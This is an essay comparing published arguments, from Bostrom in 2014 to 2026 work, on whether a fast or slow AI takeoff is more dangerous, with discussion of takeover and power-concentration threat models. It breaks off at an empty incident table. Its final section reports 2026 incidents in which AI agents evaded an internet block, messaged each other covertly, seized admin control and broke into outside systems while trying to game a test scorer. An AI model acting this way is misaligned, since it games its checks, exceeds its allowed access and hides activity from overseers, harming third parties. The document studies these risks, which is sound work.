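# Is a Fast or a Slow AI Takeoff More Dangerous? The Published Lists of Arguments Compared

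## What fast and slow takeoff mean, and what the lists compare

An AI takeoff is the transition from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly matches people across a wide range of tasks, to AI that far exceeds them in almost all areas. Nobody knows how long it would take, and proposed durations range from minutes to centuries. Researchers who fear that the transition could end in catastrophe have mostly argued about which speed is more likely. In a 2014 note for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt and Ord remarked that there had been little discussion of which speed would be better. Several authors have since published lists of reasons why a fast or a slow takeoff would be more dangerous. Their lists share many entries, but they reach opposite conclusions.

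Some of that disagreement is substantive, but some arises because authors use "fast" and "slow" to mean very different lengths of time.

### Where the line falls

The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries, as summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*. He measured from when a system reaches roughly human level to when it reaches strong superintelligence. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) quotes his definition of strong superintelligence as a level vastly beyond "contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely, based on a simple equation for the growth of intelligence.

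Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a takeoff fast if it happens over months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades, with no category in between. They also allow another endpoint for takeoff, a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work.

Bostrom calls a takeoff of either six months or three years moderate, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the first fast and the second slow. This difference matters when somebody writes that a slow takeoff gives governments time to react. The claim is about decades if "slow" has Bostrom's meaning, but it may be about two years if it has Cotton-Barratt and Ord's, and then it is much harder to believe.

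Changing the starting point has a similar effect. Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, starts counting when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and stops at 100%. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, he expects that stretch to take about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after it. By Davidson's definition this takeoff lasts years, but counting from human level, as Bostrom does, would cover only the final year or less of the same forecast.

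Paul Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) replaced capability thresholds with a test based on economic growth. Takeoff is slow if there is "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Otherwise it is fast. (Barnett points out that output might never double within a year, and calls this "no takeoff".) Christiano chose this test because he thought the real dispute was about the period before superintelligence. He expected weaker AI systems to have transformed the economy by then, and was arguing against the view that growth jumps from 3% a year to 3000% without stopping at 30%.

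The length of a takeoff does not settle which side of Christiano's line it falls on. Some invented numbers show why:

- Weaker AI pushes growth to 19% a year for four years, which is enough to double the world economy. Human-level AI then arrives, becomes superintelligent in six months, and output explodes. By Christiano's test this is a slow takeoff.
- Growth has been 3% a year. A three-year takeoff begins, and growth in those years is 10%, 30% and 100%. Over the four years before the doubling year, output grew by a factor of only about 1.5. By Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff.

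Under the test, the six-month takeoff is slow and the three-year takeoff is fast, the reverse of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's labels. Applying the test requires knowing the path of growth before and during the takeoff.

A comment under the post *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, by someone identifying as the doubling test's author, shows how sensitive the test's result can be to the growth rate of AI output. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so world output is AI output plus human output. If human output is 1 and AI output is *a*, multiplying by *g* every year, the economy first doubles within a year when 1 + *ga* = 2(1 + *a*), which gives *a* = 1/(*g* − 2). If AI output triples every year, that doubling begins when AI output equals human output. Over the preceding four years, AI has gone from almost nothing to half the economy. Assuming human output grew by 3% a year,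 total output has risen by a factor of about 2.2, so the takeoff is slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, total output rises by a factor of only about 1.7 over the preceding four years, so the takeoff is fast.

The commenter had raised their probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40 and 50%, with almost all of it on worlds close to the line between fast and slow. A safety researcher or a minister would hardly notice the difference between two such worlds. The commenter also expected AI and people working together to be worth more than the simple sum allows, which would shift the result towards a slow takeoff.

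A deeper objection is that growth may have little to do with the danger. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a very abrupt takeoff, said that in his main scenario growth stays around 5% a year until everybody suddenly dies, so 3000% growth never appears in anyone's statistics. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued more systematically that what matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and that it could come years before or after growth picks up. In one of his scenarios, a government requisitions the country's computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The machine is clever enough to neutralise its opponents quickly but far too expensive to transform the economy, so output later doubles over four years before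 it doubles over one. The growth test would class that takeoff as slow, even though the point of no return would have passed before anyone could apply the test.

Kokotajlo proposed defining a slow takeoff by the conditions that people hope it will bring: small failures to learn from, a variety of AI systems, widespread alarm, progress spread over many projects, and a world already strange before the crucial moment. This definition is closer to what people care about, but it is a poor one for comparing the lists, because visible failures and the number of competitors are themselves entries on them. If a takeoff counts as slow only when it comes with warnings, then "slow takeoffs come with warnings" is true by definition and can't count as an argument for slowness. A length of time is more useful for comparing the lists, as long as the author gives the number along with the label.

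### Speed, continuity and timelines

Barnett defines a continuous takeoff as one that roughly follows the path people would have expected from extrapolating past progress. The opposite is a jump. Katja Grace, whose work Barnett draws on, measures a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the past rate. For example, if the best score on a test has risen by one point a year and a new system adds ten points overnight, that is a ten-year jump. The measure depends on which period of the past one extrapolates from. Barnett concedes that someone who extended the trend of the 1700s would have badly underestimated the 1800s.

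A continuous takeoff can still be short. Astral Codex Ten compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, Cotra and Piper argue that once a laboratory has an AI that can fully replace its employees, it can multiply its workforce 100,000-fold. If those workers do AI research, they could produce vastly superhuman systems in under a year. The forum post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, by Raemon, expects a smooth takeoff to take less calendar time than a sharp one, on average, because people would use each generation of AI to help build the next throughout a smooth takeoff but only near the end of a sharp one. Raemon would like everyone to say "smooth" and "sharp" instead of "slow" and "fast", and has a point, though the older terms have stuck.

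A continuous curve also doesn't guarantee that anyone sees trouble coming. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear pile to sustain a chain reaction. An almost critical pile did come before it, but only one hour earlier. Continuous progress helps people only if the intermediate stages last long enough, and affect the world enough, for someone to learn from them.

A timeline is the length of time until takeoff begins, which is separate from takeoff speed. Combining short or long timelines with slow or fast takeoff gives four scenarios. The post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* uses them to reconstruct the thinking behind OpenAI's strategy. The figures here are only illustrations.

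- **Short timelines, fast takeoff.** Takeoff begins in three years and is over six months later. There is little time to prepare and less to react.
- **Short timelines, slow takeoff.** It begins in three years and lasts ten, so most of the time that people have comes while powerful systems are already in front of them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, picked this corner as the safest.
- **Long timelines, fast takeoff.** People get thirty years to prepare for machines that nobody has seen, and then six months with the machines.
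- **Long timelines, slow takeoff.** Thirty years, then ten. The post grants that in the abstract this beats the short-and-slow corner outright.

The case for short timelines and a slow takeoff depends on how the two are correlated. The post argues that a slow takeoff is more likely if it starts soon, partly because only a few companies would have to coordinate and partly because there is less hardware overhang (unused computing power that could suddenly be applied to AI). Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, suspects the opposite, that whatever makes takeoff slower probably also delays its start. Anyone who compares "slow worlds" with "fast worlds" is therefore also comparing worlds with different amounts of time before takeoff, and has to say which correlation they assume.

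Cotra's essay also shows how far the meaning of "slow" has moved since 2014. She asks everyone to assume that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She then asks how many years' worth of progress at the earlier human pace those fields would make in each calendar year afterwards.

On the fast view, AI that automates AI research improves itself to an unfathomable level within months, while physical technology barely changes. Centuries' worth of inventions then follow in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, AI also improves AI in a feedback loop, and growth is still super-exponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. But machines must also take over the physical work behind AI, which takes longer and leaves visible traces. The world still becomes unrecognisable within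 years. Cotra distinguishes both views from one held by many sceptics, that automated research speeds things up modestly, or merely keeps progress from stalling, and there is no takeoff.

Cotra's slow takeoff would count as moderate in Bostrom's terms. Her forecast leaves almost no room for what he called slow, a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, so the word "slow" is much less reassuring than it used to be. The physical side of her forecast is open to challenge. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) examines her claim that technologies such as near-light-speed spacecraft could follow within a year or two, and calls for harder thinking about what building them would require.

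### Which catastrophe?

A scorecard here means a published list of considerations for and against each takeoff speed, with or without a verdict. Each consideration is an item with a direction (it favours fast or slow) and a weight, though authors most often leave out the weight. Most of them wrote in ordinary prose rather than tables. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's note is a scorecard with three main items, all put forward in favour of slow takeoff. They give rough weights for two of them, suggesting that better-aimed safety work might be worth several times as much and that wider public concern might bring perhaps hundreds of times as much work as before. The third item is that a slow takeoff is more likely to leave many competing systems in existence, and they were unsure whether that would be good overall.

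An item also has an object, some particular disaster that it makes more or less likely. At least five kinds appear in this literature.

One danger is loss of control to misaligned AI, meaning systems with goals that their makers did not intend. Such a system might only need to persuade the people in charge that its safety measures had worked, and Kokotajlo stresses that robot armies need not be involved. A second is misuse, in which people use AI to cause mass harm, deliberately or through recklessness. A third is war between rival states as they approach superintelligence and each fears that the other will get there first.

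A small group could also seize power. In Cotra's version, if a country's six-month lead in AI turns into a centuries-long lead in weapons technology, that country probably gains a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to impose its will on everyone else. Finally, people could lose their influence gradually, without a coup or a battle. The post *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* imagines AI that is more or less under control at first, some form of property rights, and an Earth set aside as a protected zone. It still predicts, with moderate confidence, that ordinary humans and most of their interests will die out within decades, in an economy too fast for them to take part in.

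A slower takeoff could reduce some of these risks and increase others. Extra years plausibly help against misaligned AI, since researchers can study real systems and correct mistakes, but they could also make war more likely. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* raises the possibility that great-power conflict is especially likely in the run-up to superintelligence, and that the danger ends once one country has won or several have used AI to broker a stable settlement. If so, a shorter run-up would reduce the risk of war. The essay makes this argument about timelines, and its overall estimate still puts medium timelines ahead of short ones, but the same reasoning applies to any dangerous period that coincides with takeoff. If, purely for illustration, the chance of such a war were 1% in each year of takeoff, a six-month takeoff would carry a risk of about 0.5%, and a ten-year takeoff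 nearly 10%.

The gradual loss of influence depends even more on the takeoff being long, because it takes decades. It is unclear whether a long takeoff makes misuse more or less dangerous, since it gives dangerous tools time to spread but also gives defenders time to prepare. An author who considers only misaligned AI can reasonably prefer a slow takeoff, and a reader who mainly fears war can accept every item on that author's list and still prefer a fast one.

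## The published lists from 2014 to 2026

The lists start with Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (published 3 July 2014, according to the Oxford Martin School's page for the book), which was mainly about how likely each speed is. Its fourth chapter covers how long a takeoff would last, and its fifth covers whether one project would end up in command of the world. To explain why speed matters, Bostrom described what people could still do at each speed, and several items on the later lists appear in that description. He did not give reasons for preferring one speed to another.

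For Bostrom, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which leaves time for ordinary politics. People can try one approach and switch to another if it fails. They can also train new experts, negotiate treaties and design ways of enforcing them. He thought most earlier preparations would become obsolete as better solutions came into view. In a fast takeoff, which lasts minutes to days, people might notice nothing unusual until it is too late, so the outcome depends on plans already in place. At most, someone could carry out a simple act worked out in advance, which he compares to opening the nuclear suitcase.

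His moderate takeoff, lasting months or years, is the most relevant to the later lists, because it would include many of the takeoffs that recent authors call slow. Bostrom was much less encouraging about this case. People would have some chance to respond, but too little time to test different approaches or to build new political systems, surveillance regimes or security protocols, so they would have to use existing ones. A small group of insiders might keep the whole development secret. Upheaval could wreck a careful response, or it could make more radical measures possible than calmer times would allow. Bostrom's passage on the benefits of a slow takeoff therefore doesn't apply to a three-year takeoff, which falls in his moderate category.

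### Bostrom's equation and Grace's objection

Bostrom's forecast of a quick takeoff rests on one relation:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance*

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort spent making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on what one assumes about the two. Suppose a system starts at human level, scored as 1, and counts as superintelligent at 100.

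- Outside researchers supply a constant effort of 1 per year and recalcitrance is 2. The system gains 0.5 a year and takes 198 years to reach 100.
- The system does the research itself, so the effort always equals its own intelligence. Recalcitrance is still 2. Growth becomes exponential, and the system reaches 100 in about nine years.
- The system does the research itself and recalcitrance is only 0.002. It reaches 100 in a little over three days.
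- The system does the research itself, but recalcitrance rises along with its intelligence and is always twice as large. The gain is back to 0.5 a year, and the takeoff lasts 198 years again.

The equation therefore allows every speed in Bostrom's classification. He called it merely qualitative until somebody specifies how to measure its terms, and the chapter's argument depends on his reasons for expecting high effort and low recalcitrance. Effort would rise because human-level AI would attract money and talent. It would rise further after what he calls the crossover, the point beyond which the system's own work drives most of its improvement. Recalcitrance might be low because a project could buy more hardware, or because a system that had learned to read with understanding could get through a great library in weeks. Bostrom concluded that the takeoff would probably be fast or moderate,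 but he did not exclude a slow one, as Brundage points out in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of the book.

Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book that autumn, thought the case for a fast takeoff was weak. In *Superintelligence 6* she rewrote it as ten steps. The step she considered most controversial was that if effort is already high relative to difficulty before crossover, then either growth explodes or crossover is close. She used Google as a counterexample to show that a project can use its own products for years without coming near crossover. Suppose Google's staff spend about 0.5% of their working time on searches, and the company makes search 10% faster. That saves 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast.

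Grace also doubted that recalcitrance would be low at human level. Spare hardware and unread libraries can each speed a system up only once, and she expected developers to have used both before reaching that level. More interest in a project would certainly mean more effort, but much more would be needed for one project to contribute as much to its own improvement as the rest of the world does. Under her guide to the next chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), she added that if outsiders supply most of the improvement before crossover, the outside world is presumably improving about as fast as the project.

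Grace's empirical evidence was thin, since she offered only one technology, renewable energy, as a first example. Public funding for it rose steeply around 1980, but she found surprisingly little sign of the increase in measures of how well the technology performed. Brundage sets her doubts beside those of the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that intelligence is a name for many separate mental skills, so there is no single place where a project could improve it. Grace did not claim to have shown that a fast takeoff won't happen, only that Bostrom's chapter had not made the case. Her objection also doesn't bear on which speed is more dangerous, because someone can think a fast takeoff is unlikely and still think it would be worse than a slow one.

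In his fifth chapter, Bostrom argues that a faster takeoff makes it more likely that one project gains a decisive strategic advantage and can make itself a singleton, a single decision-maker at the highest level of world order with no effective rival. For example, if two projects start six months apart and takeoff lasts ten years, the follower begins when the leader is a twentieth of the way through. If takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes more than five months before the follower begins.

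Readers of *Superintelligence 7* argued about how large the jump would have to be. One estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. The commenter paulfchristiano replied that even this would bring the team's output to $10 trillion, a modest share of the world's, and that a thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another commenter objected that a project need not outproduce the world if it can steal or gain control of the armed forces. paulfchristiano still agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they took most people by surprise, but saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such changes.

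### The first lists about preference

In August 2014, a month after the book appeared, Cotton-Barratt and Ord asked whether people should want a fast or a slow takeoff. The Effective Altruism Forum cross-posted their note from the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford policy-research group. Their comparison left out how much time the world would have to prepare before the takeoff. They gave three reasons for preferring a slow takeoff and relied mainly on two: safety research would be better targeted, and there would be much more of it.

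Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that anyone who could influence the speed of takeoff should push for a slow one. But they thought technical researchers should mostly prepare for a fast one, because so little safety work would get done in that case that each extra piece would count for more. They also thought that the AI safety community had taken the advice about research seriously and perhaps neglected the advice about speed.

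Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example is neuromorphic AI, which imitates the workings of the brain. It would probably be hard to understand and control, so people worried about safety had argued against building it. But a system that is hard to understand may also have difficulty improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Because they thought a slow takeoff would be much better, Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested that people should perhaps prefer the neuromorphic route. They also worried that constant talk of self-improving AI, even as a warning, might encourage someone to build it.

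*Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) favours a hard takeoff if the first systems have the right values and stable goals. It uses "hard" for a takeoff of minutes, hours or days and "soft" for anything slower, without a precise boundary. The note argues that more intelligence would make such systems' actions better informed and more skilful, so a hard takeoff would be less disruptive than a soft one. It grants that a soft takeoff may give people chances to intervene if the first systems have design flaws. This does not contradict Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who wanted more time to solve a problem that the note assumes designers have already solved. The note addresses the separate question of how quickly a safe AI should take over from an unsafe world.

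The fullest of the early lists is *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes?*, a 2020 Effective Altruism Forum post signed KR. KR calls a takeoff slow if AI is already a significant feature of the world long before it far surpasses people in every important respect, but sets no number of years. KR compares this with a sudden takeoff, known in the field as "foom".

Many of KR's items point both ways:

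- Engineers can experiment with weaker systems first, but those systems may not reveal much about their successors.
- Familiarity could give AI the safety culture of nuclear power, or it could lead people to dismiss all concern as alarmist.
- Governments and other institutions would have a better chance to see a dangerous project coming, but that helps only if they are competent enough to stop it.
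- A sudden takeoff stakes everything on one team. A slow one more likely produces several well-behaved AIs, none of which need prevent somebody else from building a bad one.

KR also lists two side effects that the 2014 note leaves out. Mass unemployment could cause unrest before the most dangerous systems exist, and rapid change could make today's policy work irrelevant by the time anyone needs it.

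KR concludes that slow takeoff seems safer overall, though much of the benefit depends on institutional competence or luck. This is considerably weaker than Cotton-Barratt and Ord's recommendation to push for a slow takeoff. KR also disagrees with their advice about research, and thinks slow takeoff deserves more attention than it would get from a strategy of preparing for a fast one. The post describes itself mainly as a list of considerations and warns against treating it as a final conclusion.

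Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) raises a difficulty for lists that rank fast and slow takeoff, though it does not rank them in the same way itself. Carlsmith asks whether people would correct an AI that had started to seek power against its designers' intentions. In an easy case, a laboratory notices the system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. In a hard one, the system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers.

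He separates the speed of takeoff from other properties that people tend to bundle with it: whether progress is continuous, whether several developers are close in capability, and whether AI is improving AI. A list that compares a sudden takeoff by one self-improving system with a gradual one involving many companies changes all of these as well as the speed, so any of them might account for the difference in danger.

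### Timelines enter the comparison in 2023

Sam Altman favored short timelines with a slow takeoff in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in February 2023. He wrote that many people at OpenAI considered this "the safest quadrant" of the four combinations of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff. He gave no durations.

He gives his reasons in one sentence, and only one of them is an argument that slow is safer, namely that a slower takeoff gives people more time to solve the safety problem empirically and to adapt. The rest, about easier coordination and a smaller hardware overhang, is an argument that starting early is a way to get a slow takeoff. As the chief executive of a frontier company, he also has an obvious interest in believing this.

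The same claim prompted *Are short timelines actually bad?*, a 2023 LessWrong post whose author complained of seeing little serious discussion of it. The post is about whether to speed up or slow down AI progress, so most of its arguments concern timelines. The author lists several reasons to speed up: avoiding a race with China, keeping comparatively careful companies in the lead, letting those companies set an example, and smoothing out takeoff by using up computing power before a large surplus accumulates. The author also argues against speeding up, because much research does not need more powerful systems, existing language models are good enough for useful experiments, and the field needs time to grow. By one estimate, the number of technical safety researchers was growing by 28% a year.

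The author tentatively agreed with Altman about which quadrant was safest, but would still have slowed AI progress immediately because they believed takeoff had already begun. If it had, slowing progress in 2023 would make takeoff slower rather than delay its start. The author was much less sure about a complete five-year stop and would probably not have gone back in time to prevent the founding of OpenAI and DeepMind. In the comments, one reader tentatively preferred the opposite quadrant, long timelines with a fast takeoff.

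*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) is the most careful defence of Altman's position, although its two authors neither worked at OpenAI nor fully accepted the position. They wanted Altman to be able to recognise the reasoning as his own. They narrowed the claim to takeoffs that are both slow and continuous, because they thought this made the claim stronger and was probably what he meant.

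The case they built needs four things to be true:

- A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one.
- It is more likely if timelines are short.
- A month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, for safety research, regulation and people's adaptation to AI.
- Someone can actually get through a short-timeline, slow takeoff safely.

If the claim about the relative value of time is false, the argument for an early start fails, even if slow takeoffs are safer and early ones tend to be slow. The world would then have given up years of preparation for something worth less. If the claim is true, its consequences are odd for a safety argument. The leading company may do better to use all the computing power available, so that progress does not jump later, and releasing powerful systems may be safer than holding them back. The authors gave no overall verdict. They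 admitted that they understood the claim about release least well, since it depends mostly on how hard it is to make AI safe. They also conceded that a slow takeoff probably means more developers and wider access to powerful models, a disadvantage they think short timelines partly offset.

A commenter objected that companies cannot choose a slow takeoff, because the speed depends mostly on the technology. If so, a list can establish which takeoff people should hope for without giving a company a reason to move faster. The post's reply was that important companies were acting on the belief whether or not it was true.

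### The question in 2025 and 2026

Much of the more recent work on takeoff uses the advantage of slowness as a step in another argument. *Why They Disagree* (2025) catalogues 143 arguments from debates about AI risk and groups some of them under the question of how quickly decisive capabilities could emerge. One of these is that physical and infrastructural limits rule out a fast takeover, so society has time to observe, debate and respond. Slowness is a reason for optimism in this argument, and the dispute is over whether it will happen.

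*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of the field, repeats Bostrom's categories but then describes a gradual takeoff, without noting the difference in definitions, as one that unfolds over years and gives people time to observe progress, develop safety measures and adapt governance. Bostrom would class that takeoff as moderate, and he expected it to leave too little time for most of those things. The survey usefully adds that if capabilities grow quickly inside laboratories but spread slowly through the economy, outsiders may see little until a company releases a system. Supporters of a gradual takeoff generally expect capabilities and their economic spread to advance together, while those who expect a rapid takeoff think the two could advance at different speeds.

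*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is closer to a list of dangers. It considers a century's worth of technological progress in a few years, and the series of hard-to-reverse decisions this would bring about new weapons, AI-enabled autocracy, resources in space and digital beings that might deserve moral consideration. Speed matters because people cannot think, talk and learn ten times as fast to keep up. If every process in history accelerated equally, the same events would simply happen sooner. The paper asks readers to imagine that the technology of 1925 to 2025 had arrived on schedule while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of normal waking time, as if the century had passed in a decade. The argument favours a slower transition because it would help people make better decisions, and it applies even if AI systems do exactly what their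 makers intend.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a research note dated 22 January 2026, compares how much people trying to improve the outcome can achieve if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It favours timelines of two to ten years for reducing the risk of an AI takeover, and timelines of more than ten years for improving a future in which AI does not take over. It estimates that such a future is worth 30 to 50% more on the 2035 timeline than on the 2027 one, and 55 to 90% more than on the 2045 one. The main reasons are that power is more likely to become extremely concentrated if AI comes early, and that authoritarian governments are likely to have more influence if it comes late. Forethought calls the method rough, and the figures depend heavily on political judgments that many readers will not share.

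Forethought discusses the 2014 question in this note only as a step in its reasoning. It expects a faster takeoff to raise the risk that AI takes over, because the best ways to prevent this rely on weaker, trusted systems to train, monitor and restrain stronger ones, and these methods work less well when capabilities increase rapidly. Institutions also get less warning.

The note reverses Altman's link between timelines and speed. Like Cotra, Forethought expects late takeoffs to be slower, and it adds as a further reason that AI will probably automate software research before the slower work of designing and manufacturing chips, so an early takeoff would run mainly on the quickest feedback loop. If Forethought is right, Altman's safest quadrant is unlikely, and a company that hurries towards it is more likely to get short timelines with a fast takeoff. Bostrom also returned to timing in a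 2026 paper, which is mostly about the value of delay.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its researchers do not think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but believe they can postpone it until the world is ready. A target date leaves the 2014 question partly open, since the world could meet that date by starting takeoff late, making takeoff last longer, or both.

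Toby Ord addressed the question more directly in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded on 2 July 2026, twelve years after his note with Cotton-Barratt. He compared two versions of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. In the older version, one program rewrites its own code and reaches superintelligence before anyone can intervene. In the other, thousands of researchers and AI systems work together and improvement is gradual. Ord thought the gradual version somewhat safer, because people can stay involved and give feedback when something goes wrong. Like Grace in 2014, he doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, and he thought progress might flatten out.

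Even a temporary acceleration worried Ord, for four reasons. Safety work could fall behind. A misaligned system that helped to design its successor could pass its goals on. Five years' progress in one year could skip the smaller failures that would otherwise have led to regulation. And a laboratory with a one-year lead could end up many effective years ahead, which would intensify racing and concentrate power. In 2014 Ord and his co-author were unsure whether more competitors would be good overall, but in the interview he clearly counted the prospect of one runaway leader against a fast takeoff.

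Ord did not say how many months would count as fast. He was comparing rates of progress, so his answer applies to the 2014 question, though it does not use that question's definitions. He also supports a moratorium on superintelligence, but admitted that it could backfire if computing power accumulated or if many developers reached a level just below the permitted limit, ready to race when the moratorium ended. He replied that governments could extend the restrictions to the few companies that make crucial chipmaking equipment.

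### The five items side by side

The table shows how each list uses the five recurring items. "Mixed" means the author gives points on both sides or raises the item without saying which speed it supports. "Absent" means the author does not use the item to compare speeds, even if it appears elsewhere in the text. The table omits the 2017 note because its only argument, that a well-designed AI should finish the transition quickly, is not one of the five.

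Some entries required judgment. "Warning signs" includes any claim that people would notice trouble earlier at one speed. "Research time" includes Cotton-Barratt and Ord's expectation that researchers would understand the threat better, and "institutional response" includes their expectation of wider public concern. Hardware overhang is a cause of faster takeoff, so "favours slow" in that row means the author wants to use up or avoid an overhang to slow takeoff. Bostrom's entry there is "absent" because he discusses spare hardware only as a reason to expect a quick takeoff. The column for *Are short timelines actually bad?* leaves out its points about China and the leading companies because they concern when takeoff starts.

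| Item | Bostrom, chapters 4 and 5 (2014) | Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2014) | KR (2020) | Altman (2023) | *Are short timelines actually bad?* (2023) | *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* (2023) | Forethought (2026) | Ord interview (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | favours slow | absent | mixed | absent | favours slow | favours slow | favours slow | favours slow |
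| Research time | favours slow | favours slow | favours slow | favours slow | favours slow | favours slow | favours slow | favours slow |
| Number of competitors | mixed | mixed | mixed | absent | absent | favours fast | favours slow | favours slow |
| Hardware overhang | absent | absent | absent | favours slow | favours slow | favours slow | absent | mixed |
| Institutional response | favours slow | favours slow | mixed | favours slow | absent | favours slow | favours slow | favours slow |

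## Whether warning signs appear in time

Most of the lists that mention warning signs count them in favour of a slow takeoff. The hope is that people will see weaker AI systems go wrong, and learn from it, before any system is strong enough to do irreparable harm. The argument needs four things to be true:

1. A slow takeoff includes a period in which AI systems can do visible harm but cannot yet cause a catastrophe. The systems of that period are precursor systems.
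2. Some precursor systems misbehave where people can see it.
3. Their misbehaviour resembles what stronger systems would do.
4. People notice it, and understand it, before the stronger systems arrive.

The argument fails if any of these claims is false. For example, someone who gives each claim an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole argument about 41%.

A takeoff that is both long and continuous almost has to include such a period. Neither property is enough alone. A ten-year takeoff could consist of nine quiet years and a jump, and Yudkowsky's nuclear pile example shows that a continuous takeoff could also lack such a period.

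Also, a warning sign counts in favor of slow takeoff only if a fast takeoff would not bring it. If an AI system causes an alarming accident two years before takeoff begins, people get that warning whichever kind of takeoff follows. The extra signs come during takeoff, from systems at or above roughly human level. Those systems resemble the dangerous ones more closely than earlier systems do, but they may also be better at hiding what they do.

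For the same reason, the incidents of 2026 are not evidence that takeoff will be slow. They do show whether AI systems misbehave visibly and how long people take to notice.

### The 2026 incidents and how long detection took

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools.) OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in a supposedly sealed environment, with some safeguards switched off. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the episode for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined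 the attack. Many had been given tasks that, by mistake, had no solution, so they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. The investigators concluded that the attack was mostly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked.

There had been signs for two months before the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run tried on 8 May to get around a block on internet access so that it could finish a task. Within a week, other agents were leaving messages for each other on an internal service, and an internal team noticed some of this around 26 May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking tests but advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' activity knocked out the internal service, and staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. Staff fixed the weaknesses they knew about and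 restarted the tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in began.

OpenAI's staff had therefore detected the misbehaviour several times without understanding it. The company says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the messages between agents were. Even after Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, OpenAI first contacted it as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned the truth when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so while dealing with its own intruder. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in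 hindsight, some of them could have led it to respond earlier.

OpenAI's disclosure led the AI company Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything.

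The third case took longest to come out. In June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into non-public files behind a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that the access happened on 18 June and was discovered on 11 August, in a review of misaligned model activity. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, puts the access in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September at an address for tip-offs from the public, and nobody there saw the message until the next day. OpenAI said it spent the month between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI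 took ‘way too long’*. The government had not detected the intrusion on its own, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that its investigation would also look into why.

| Incident | Break-in began | Developer connected its models to it | Delay | What led the developer to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
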